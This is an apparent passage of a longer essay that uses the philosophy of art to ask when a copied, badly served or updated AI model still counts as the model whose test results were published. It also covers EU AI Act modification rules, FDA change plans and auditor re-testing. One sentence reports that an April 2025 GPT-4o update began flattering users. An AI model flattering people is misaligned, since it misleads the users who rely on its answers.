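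Comparing every performance with the score itself, and allowing at most ten wrong notes, would stop the chain, as a fixed reference did for D. But one performance can then count as a performance of two nearly identical scores. This seldom matters in music, because composers rarely write two symphonies that differ by a few notes. Developers, however, constantly produce checkpoints, quantized copies and light fine-tunes that are very close to one another, so a similar allowance for models could often make one file count as two models.

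A model run can depart from its specification, as a musical performance can depart from its score. When Ollama added an extra marker to Pape and colleagues' prompts, the run used the specified weights but not the prompts as written. Whether it counts as correct under Goodman's rule therefore depends on how much the publisher has specified.

Musical scores also leave gaps. Tempo markings aren't precise enough to be part of a notation in Goodman's sense, so two performances can sound very different and both comply with the same score. Goodman did not see this as a fault in his theory, and compared defining a literary work to defining a metal, which doesn't require listing all its significant chemical properties. But for B, the undefined properties may include the test result, as they did for the DeepSeek model on Ollama.

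### Poor instances are still instances

Richard Wollheim, in *Art and Its Objects* (1968), treated repeatable works such as symphonies as types. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens*, he thought that a type is more closely related to its instances than a property such as whiteness is. Whiteness isn't itself white, but the American flag, as a type, is rectangular like its instances. Most performances of Beethoven's Ninth have the same key and number of bars as the work itself. Wollheim observed that people often talk about a type as though it were an especially important instance.

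The only properties of an instance that also belong to its type are those it has *because* it is an instance of that type. If someone coughs during the slow movement of Beethoven's Ninth, the cough is part of that evening's performance but not of the symphony.

"This model scores 72%" is a statement about a type, based on one or more runs. Under Wollheim's principle, the publisher can make this statement only if the runs scored 72% because they were runs of that model. This is a good reason to attribute much of the DeepSeek model's drop on Ollama to the software rather than to the model. The higher score on the reference program isn't due to the weights alone either, because every run uses some settings.

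A type also cannot be the set of its instances. A set changes whenever it gains or loses a member, so B's download would turn the publisher's model into a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that all types without instances would be the same type, since each would be the empty set. Two models whose last copies had been deleted would then become one model.

Nicholas Wolterstorff, another American philosopher, classed artworks and species as *norm kinds*, which can have properly and improperly formed instances. A three-legged polar bear is still a polar bear, and a performance with wrong notes is still a performance of the work, though an incorrect one. *Type Realism Reconsidered* (Irmak, 2023) describes a similar account by the philosopher Julian Dodd, in which a property is *normative* for a type if nothing can be a properly formed instance of the type without it.

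The idea of a norm kind fits a badly served model, such as the DeepSeek model on Ollama, much better than Goodman's rule does, but somebody has to supply the norms. In music, they come from the score and the customs of performers. Moonshot AI supplies them for its Kimi models by publishing settings that hosts must enforce. If a developer specifies no temperature, runs at 0, 0.5 and 1 are all proper, and their evaluation scores can still differ. The idea also sets no limit on how bad a performance can get before it stops being a performance of the work.

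### Identical notes, two works

Jerrold Levinson argued in 1980 that history matters even to music and literature. Levinson (1998) explains in *The ontology of music* that a composer working in a particular musical and historical context indicates a structure, which means selecting it and laying it down as the one to be performed. The structure includes both the sounds and the means of performance, such as the instruments. On this view, the work is the structure as that composer indicated it in that context.

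On one view, two composers who independently write the same notes a century apart have written two works. One may be original and the other old-fashioned, and by Leibniz's Law a single work can't be both. By the same reasoning, two developers who independently arrived at the same weights would have made two models.

The usual test case is a story by Jorge Luis Borges about Pierre Menard, a French writer who tries to produce a novel that matches Cervantes' *Don Quixote* word for word. Levinson thinks Menard's novel would be a different work, because identical words can differ in meaning when different authors write them. Goodman thought Menard would only have made another copy of *Don Quixote*, though Menard might have suggested a new interpretation of it. Goodman added that if a "mad computer" had produced his own copy by accident, reading it would still have counted as reading the novel.

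D'Cruz and Magnus don't trust intuitions about this case, because anyone who found the full text of *Don Quixote* on an abandoned computer would assume that somebody had copied it, and that assumption is hard to set aside. They propose a shorter example, in which two comedians who have never met both write that, according to a recent study, four out of five people make up 80% of the world's population. They argue that the comedians wrote different jokes, because the first could have attributed the finding to scientists in Albany instead, and it would still have been her joke even though its wording no longer matched his.

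D'Cruz and Magnus explain why both answers are attractive by extending a suggestion Joseph Moore made about music. The word "work" can mean an *S-work*, which is a structure, or a *P-work*, which has a particular provenance. The comedians wrote one S-joke and two P-jokes. People rarely notice the ambiguity because copies normally share both structure and origin.

"Model" seems to be ambiguous in the same way. When B compares hashes, B is checking whether two files contain the same S-model. "The model that Anthropic released in September 2026 as Claude Fable 5.1" refers to a P-model. If Anthropic had chosen a slightly earlier checkpoint, people would still have called it Fable 5.1. Two people can therefore disagree about whether something is "the same model" without disagreeing about any fact.

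Platonists about types reject Levinson's account. They hold that musical works exist eternally, so composers cannot create them. As Irmak sets out the argument, a type exists whenever the property of being one of its instances exists. Properties exist at all times, so types do too. Dodd adds that two types are the same if they set the same condition for their instances. If that condition is only a pattern of sounds, composers who write identical notes have arrived at the same work.

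Robert Howell, who believes that people create musical works, replies that the condition also refers to the composer's act, so the relevant property can't have existed before the composer did. Irmak instead rejects the first step. He argues that people can make types, and that similar reasoning would show that the kind *telephone* existed before the first telephone. A determined Platonist would not mind this consequence, but it shows how much others would have to accept along with the argument.

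Platonism sounds less strange when applied to weights. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits, so there are 2 to the power of 128 billion possible files of that size. Each file corresponds to a whole number, and a Platonist could say that training finds one of these numbers rather than creating it, but B needs the same file either way.

### Whether a match makes an instance

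Lee Walters, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, points out that even if Cervantes and Menard wrote two different works with the same words, every copy of the text could be a copy of both.

Peter Lamarque holds a view of this kind, but Walters finds its consequences odd. On that view, a text produced by chance could have been a copy of *Don Quixote* before Cervantes wrote the book, and a lost work could have copies after every trace of it had disappeared. Walters concludes that a matching text is not enough to make something an instance of a work. He is drawn to the view that an instance must also have a causal link to the work's creation, but admits that the arguments so far don't establish it.

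Lamarque's best example is two poets, Black and White, who wrote identical poems. A reader who wants Black's poem but has only White's book can read White's text as Black's and miss nothing. Walters replies that people can learn about one thing by examining another. For example, they can appreciate the beauty of the *Mona Lisa* from a reproduction, and they could study dinosaur footprints from recreations.

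This reply is very helpful for re-runs because, if the numbers match the publisher's, B can learn how the publisher's model answers the 198 questions without deciding whether the file is an instance of that model. A causal link alone is much less useful, because a heavily fine-tuned descendant of the publisher's model may answer quite differently.

### Works made from instructions

The artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for his *Wall Drawings*, and other people drew them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers how Goodman's theory could deal with them. The instructions may be one work, much like a piece of literature, and each finished drawing a separate work, like a variation on a theme. Or the work may be a compound of the instructions and the drawings.

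Like these instructions, C's training recipe specifies what to do without determining every feature of the result, since models trained from different seeds can refuse different prompts. Treating the recipe and the trained models as separate works fits this best. Researchers can then attribute an average score to the recipe and a list of refused prompts to one model. If they treated the whole family as one compound work, they would have no name for the individual model the publisher tested.

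Goodman made a similar distinction between the dialogue and the stage directions of a play. The dialogue works as a score, because it determines which words the actors must speak, and a listener can recover it from the performance. The stage directions don't determine exactly what the actors do, and an audience can't recover them from the performance. Most training recipes are like stage directions. The recipe for Open-1B is more like dialogue, because anyone who follows it exactly gets the same weights, but it can't be recovered from the weights alone.

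Goodman also accepted that some works have no settled identity. He thought this was true of a John Cage composition whose score was closer to a drawing than to a notation. The same may be true of a result published under an alias with no date or settings. The publisher must have tested some configuration, but the published description doesn't determine which later runs count as repeating the test.

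Conservators face a practical version of this problem when a museum sets up an installation again or restages a performance. Over the past twenty years they have borrowed heavily from the philosophy of music to decide whether the result is authentic. One approach asks whether the new showing follows the artist's explicit directions, as a performance follows a score, or closely resembles earlier showings. Critics consider this too narrow and prefer to treat the work as a type. A work can then have several versions, each with its own showings, and viewers may reasonably disagree about whether a new showing still presents the same work.

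Suppose an installation uses a light bulb that is no longer made. If the artist specified that bulb, the museum can't comply with the score. By the other approach, the museum could use a modern bulb and record the result as a new version of the work. A provider that replaces its GPUs is in a similar position. Anthropic's policy resembles an artist's directions, since it fixes the weights and configuration of a model ID but lets the serving infrastructure change. Many people would let an artist decide which changes matter to the work, but a provider can't decide whether a change affects a test result, because that is a question of fact. Recording versions would suit evaluators better, as long as the provider gave each version an identifier and a date.

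### Parts of a model and their counterparts in art

The table matches the parts of an evaluated model with the things they most resemble in art.

| Part | Counterpart | What they share | How they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Text of a novel | Anyone with the text can copy it exactly | An author chooses the words, but nobody chooses the individual weights |
| Served run | Performance of a piece of music | The same source can give good and bad results | Audiences may enjoy variation, while evaluators try to remove or measure it |
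| Training recipe | Instructions for a wall drawing | Other people can carry them out | Differences between trained models may be invisible until someone tests for them |
| Model card | Programme note | It describes the thing without supplying it | People rely on the card's scores when they choose a model |

The model card has the least controversial counterpart, the programme note. A programme note can give a symphony's composer and length, but an orchestra couldn't play the symphony from it. Likewise, E couldn't run the model from the card.

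### A leaked copy, a coincidence and a bad host

If somebody steals the publisher's weights and posts them online, Goodman and Levinson would both have to accept the leaked file as a genuine copy, because its numbers match the publisher's and came from the publisher's training run. A test of the leaked file is a test of the publisher's model, even if having the file is illegal.

A thief who offers the file under a new name as their own work commits plagiarism rather than forgery. D'Cruz and Magnus note that the two problems mirror each other, since presenting Pound's poem as one's own is plagiarism and presenting one's own painting as a Hopper is forgery. A host that serves a cheaper model under the publisher's name is closer to committing forgery.

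The views diverge if two developers independently arrive at identical weights. They have made one model by Goodman's rule and two by Levinson's. This will practically never happen by accident, and anyone who found two identical files would rightly suspect copying, but the case shows which claims depend on history. The two files would have the same expected score under the same conditions. But if only one developer had trained on the test questions, the claim "this developer kept the test questions out of the training data" would be true only of the other.

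A tester can also use a model's history to decide what to test. Goodman considered an original painting and a copy that nobody can yet tell apart. He argued that knowing which is the original already matters, because it encourages people to look for differences they may later learn to see. Similarly, if two models give the same answers to 198 questions and D learns that one is a quantized copy, D has a reason to test refusals, where the models may still differ.

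The disagreement over the badly served model is about what to call the run. Goodman would not count it as an instance if it broke an instruction that is part of the notation. Wolterstorff could accept it as an improper instance. In Levinson's theory, the answer would depend on whether the developer had specified the engine and settings, as a composer specifies the instruments. All three could agree that B should correct the settings and run the test again.

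### Where the comparison breaks down

Weights are both a text that anyone can copy and the product of a particular process. The same is true of novels, and D'Cruz and Magnus define an art as allographic precisely when its works can be considered either as structures or as products of a history. An important difference is that a composer chooses the notes, while a developer chooses a recipe and lets training set the weights. If Levinson's theory applies to models at all, the act of indication is probably the developer's choice of one checkpoint for release.

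A developer's purpose also counts for less than an artist's. Dilworth (2001), in *Artworks versus Designs*, imagines two sculptors who can't afford separate bronzes and so work on the same one. Each treats the other's changes as an assistant's and exhibits the finished object under a different title. Dilworth argues that they have made two sculptures from one object, because their artistic intentions differed. Two designers who worked on one car in this way would produce only one design, since a single car can't belong to two distinct types of car.

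In this respect, models resemble designs more than artworks. If two teams took turns fine-tuning one network, one to make it a better tutor and the other to make it a better programmer, they would end up with one set of weights. Those weights would get the same expected score whichever team submitted them. In *Musical Works as ‘Indicated Type’*, Tanabe proposes extending Levinson's theory from music to artefacts. This would give designs a history too, but that history wouldn't affect how the network answers a question.

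A more serious problem is that evaluators want to predict behaviour, and theories of art weren't made for that. Goodman separated the question of which work an orchestra played from the question of how well it played. Nobody can predict from a glowing review of one performance of the Fifth how a school orchestra will play it next week. But a buyer who reads that a model scored 72% wants to know how it will do in their own set-up.

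A dispute over digital images comes closer to this concern. According to D'Cruz and Magnus, John Zeimbekis holds that two displays show the same picture only if they give a viewer the same experience of colour. Manufacturers achieve this by keeping the differences between screens too small for people to see. D'Cruz and Magnus disagree, pointing out that in the 1980s the same black-and-white image file could appear green on one monitor and amber on another and still be the same image. In a published reply, Zeimbekis maintains that people can replicate digital pictures even though the pictures have no notation in Goodman's sense.

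D'Cruz and Magnus seem right about what people call the same image. But Zeimbekis's standard suits test results better, because a published score holds on another machine only if the differences between the machines hardly affect it.

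## When an updated model still counts as the one evaluated

Theories of works and instances mostly compare things that exist at the same time, such as two copies of a text. In an update, however, the provider changes a single service while people go on using it. D concerns whether the service that answers in July is still the one the publisher tested in January, though altered.

### The ship and its planks

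In an ancient puzzle, the Athenians preserve the ship of Theseus by replacing each plank as it rots, until no original planks are left. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes added a second ship, built from the discarded planks. The repaired ship has the unbroken history and the second has the original parts, but they can't both be the ship that Theseus sailed.

A hosted model can end up in the same position. Suppose the provider gradually replaces the hardware, the system prompt, the filters and finally the weights, while an archive keeps January's files and runs them elsewhere. D should use the archive to repeat the publisher's test. But a hospital whose doctors rely on the service needs to know whether January's results still apply to the current version.

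The strictest view, called mereological essentialism, is that an artefact stays the same only as long as it keeps exactly the same parts. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls this too strict to be useful, because only things that never change physically could persist. Developers have to retrain AI systems as customers, patients and data change, and on this view each retraining would make a new system, as would each replaced processor. Under the rule of equal weights, replacing a processor doesn't make a new system, but retraining still does. That suits B, who wants to repeat a test, but the hospital can't use the rule to judge whether an old result is still a good guide.

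### Ferrario's criterion

Ferrario wants a rule that lets a system survive retraining. His theory is about whole AI systems, and he treats a trained model as one part of a system, so it applies to the served configuration rather than to the weights alone. Two systems that began operating at the same time are identical, as systems of a given kind, if they meet three conditions:

1. They have the same *techno-function*, which is the technical task their designers intended, such as predicting credit-risk scores from financial data.
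2. They have the same *trustworthiness profile*, which is the set of commitments they must keep. Ferrario's examples include accuracy above 90% and a false positive rate of at most 7.5% across demographic groups.
3. They have the same *trustworthiness level*, a number that sums up how well they keep those commitments.

In his simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 if it is lower. A system that goes from 94% to 91% after retraining stays at level 1 and remains the same system, even if every weight has changed. If it falls to 89%, its level drops to 0.5 and it becomes a different system.

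In his introduction, Ferrario asks only for "compatible" levels, but his formal definition requires equal ones. He explains in the appendix that a rule based on the distance between levels would easily break transitivity, as the "within three points" rule did for scores. Requiring equal levels avoids the contradiction, but only by sorting systems into bands, as rounding every score would.

He considers the worry that systems would go in and out of existence as their performance varies, and answers that people can define the levels so that small variations don't matter. This works for a system that stays well away from a boundary between levels, but any scale with more than one level has a boundary somewhere, and there a tiny difference in accuracy is enough to make a new system.

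### Two rivals and a repaired app

Under Ferrario's criterion, credit-scoring systems from two rival companies are the same system if they launch on the same day with the same commitments and trustworthiness level. He accepts such results, and gives the example of two machines that sort parcels with different deep-learning models. He counts them as identical "as sorting robots" whenever their trustworthiness levels are equal, though he adds that the managers who pay for them find this hard to accept.

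The two rival systems could still treat the same people differently. If each is right about 92% of the same 1,000 loan applicants, each makes 80 mistakes, and if they make no mistakes about the same applicant, they disagree about 160 people. By Leibniz's Law, they can't be one and the same thing, because one rejects an applicant the other accepts. Ferrario can reply that he claims only identity within a kind, and that a narrower kind would separate them. He allows the techno-function to specify the type of network and even its number of layers. But then whether two systems count as identical depends on how much detail someone chooses to include, and his theory doesn't settle that choice. His relation is easier to accept if it means "equally good at the same job", which may be what a buyer wants to know.

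The criterion works less well for change over time. Ferrario describes a system whose accuracy declines although nothing else about it changes, and concludes that it has not persisted as the same system. But if customers' habits have changed and the weights and settings haven't, a re-run on the publisher's 198 questions should still give about 72%. The criterion would then count an unchanged system as new, even though the published score is still reproducible.

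Ferrario's example of a fitness app also seems to conflict with his definition. A bug gives some users worse advice, and the app's trustworthiness falls. Engineers then replace the model with a better one, which restores the original level of trustworthiness under the same commitments. The formula compares only the two dates, so by the formula the app before the bug is identical to the app after the repair. But Ferrario says the app did not persist and the company may fairly sell it as new. He mentions elsewhere that the criterion relies on a continuous path between the two dates, which would explain his answer, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

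Ferrario is right that people who depend on a system usually care more about its commitments than about its parts. The difficulty comes from combining all the commitments into one level and drawing a single verdict from it.

### Asking about one claim at a time

The alternative is to ask whether each published claim still holds after the update. This avoids having to decide whether the whole model is "the same". For example, an update can leave a knowledge score valid but make a refusal rate obsolete.

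In an invented example, the publisher claimed in January that the model scored 72% on the science test, averaged over 13 runs, and refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests. In March the provider fine-tunes the model to be more helpful. Before testing the new version, D decides that a science score within two points of January's is close enough and that the refusal rate may fall by at most one point.

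| Claim | January | After the update | 90% interval for the change | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science score | 72.0% | 71.6% | −1.5 to +0.7 points | Up to 2 points either way |
| Dangerous requests refused | 98.0% | 94.0% | −5.4 to −2.6 points | A fall of up to 1 point |

The first interval lies entirely within the allowed range, so D can keep using the 72%, though this interval rests on the earlier assumption about how the model's certainty varies between questions. The second interval lies entirely outside the allowed range, and the model now answers 60 dangerous requests, up from 20, so D should stop citing the January refusal rate. After this update, a buyer of homework software and a regulator could correctly reach different conclusions about whether they need a new evaluation.

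This avoids the question of identity, but that does no harm to most users of a test result. The question of who is responsible for a model, however, needs an answer that doesn't vary from claim to claim.

A more practical objection is that nobody can re-test every claim after every update, and people may not think to test the one that matters. OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o mostly looked good, but users found that the model had begun to flatter them. Claims about a model's history can also go out of date. If the provider adds training data, somebody has to check that the new data doesn't include the test questions, even if every answer is unchanged.

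### New systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. Providers must show in a conformity assessment that their systems meet these requirements. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the requirements apply from December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that systems already in service by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

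The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An explanatory passage of the Act, on the Commission's *Recital 128* page, says the modified system should be considered "a new AI system".

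This trigger depends fairly closely on behaviour, since many of the requirements concern how well and how safely the system works. But Recital 128 also covers changes that may affect compliance. Its examples, a new operating system and a new software architecture, are proxies for a change in behaviour. The wider wording is sensible because the effect of a change is unknown until someone tests it. The recital makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them at the start.

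CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also starts using it to choose employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, this would likely be a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which could change how well it performs for different demographic groups. It might lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version.

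CERRE treats the first assessment as the reference point for all these cases. The provider can therefore choose strategically how broadly to describe its planned changes, because a broader description means fewer later changes count as substantial. When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

### Changes approved in advance

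A manufacturer applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a medical device can include a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application. Whether an update needs a new application therefore depends on the device's behaviour to the extent that the plan contains performance tests that each new version has to pass.

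Such a plan covers one system at a time, and CERRE describes a hospital where that isn't enough. System A estimates the risk of an operation, and System C later monitors the patient on the ward, using A's estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. A's provider retrains it on more recent patients under an agreed plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so C may work less well even though its files are unchanged and would still match a fixed hash. The claim about how C performs with the inputs it receives can no longer be relied on, and only a test of the two systems together would reveal the problem.

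### The same model throughout its life

The European Commission takes another approach to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. According to the text hosted by the trade site PPC Land (2025), anything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. By this rule, GPT-4o was the same model before and after the April update, and the two versions of o3 would also be the same model if they came from the same pretraining run.

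A test result for one version may not hold for the next. The guidelines require the provider to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risks, to keep assessing them. A provider can't escape these duties by saying that an update has replaced the earlier model. A broad notion of sameness works well here because the rule is about responsibility.

The rule changes when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which is a proxy for these changes in behaviour. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk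 and a third of 10²³ for any other.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, so a company that retrains all the weights reaches the threshold with about a third as much data as the original developer used. For the Pythia models, that is 100 billion tokens. Much lighter fine-tuning can change which requests a model refuses. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and says it may revise its approach.

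The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes the compute proxy sound more decisive than the guidelines do, since it says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a response to the Commission's consultation filed in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that direct tests of capability are the best measure. It accepts compute for the near term because a number gives companies legal certainty, and notes that the EU's AI Office had called compute an "imperfect proxy". That seems fair, since a company can calculate its compute before training but can measure a change in behaviour only afterwards. However, a modification below the threshold could still invalidate a safety result.

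Ristea and Mavroudis describe California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) as requiring developers to disclose and justify substantial modifications. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "substantially modified" and instead has large developers explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. Each developer's criteria therefore determine whether a change in the model's behaviour triggers disclosure.

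### Carrying results over to the released version

An auditor who tests a model before release faces the same problem on a shorter timescale. Ristea and Mavroudis say that if the auditor can identify the released system, the certificate should stand when that system is the one audited, and otherwise the auditor should certify it again. Without reliable identification, auditors have to either repeat the whole audit on a fixed schedule or treat every request as though it might reach an uncertified system, and both are expensive.

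Evaluators have mostly responded to model updates by testing again, as ARC Prize did with o3 and AISI did with Mythos Preview. Retesting is safest when the weights have changed, because nobody can tell from the weights alone which answers will be different.

If the provider says exactly what it changed, some claims may carry over without a full re-test. Suppose the provider's only change is to add a safety filter after the audit but before the release. The auditor can pass the 198 science questions and the recorded answers through the filter, and if it blocks or alters none of them, the science score stands. The auditor does need to re-test the refusal rate, because the filter is meant to change it. A certificate that listed each claim separately would let the auditor renew some and withdraw others.

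Ristea and Mavroudis also mention proposals to adapt semantic versioning to AI systems. In ordinary software, a developer who moves from version 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 signals a small repair, while one who moves to 2.0.0 warns that programs relying on the old version may stop working. The developer of a language model would have to know which uses an update breaks before choosing the number. The number would be more useful if the provider published it with a list of the claims it had re-tested and the size of each change since the original evaluation.
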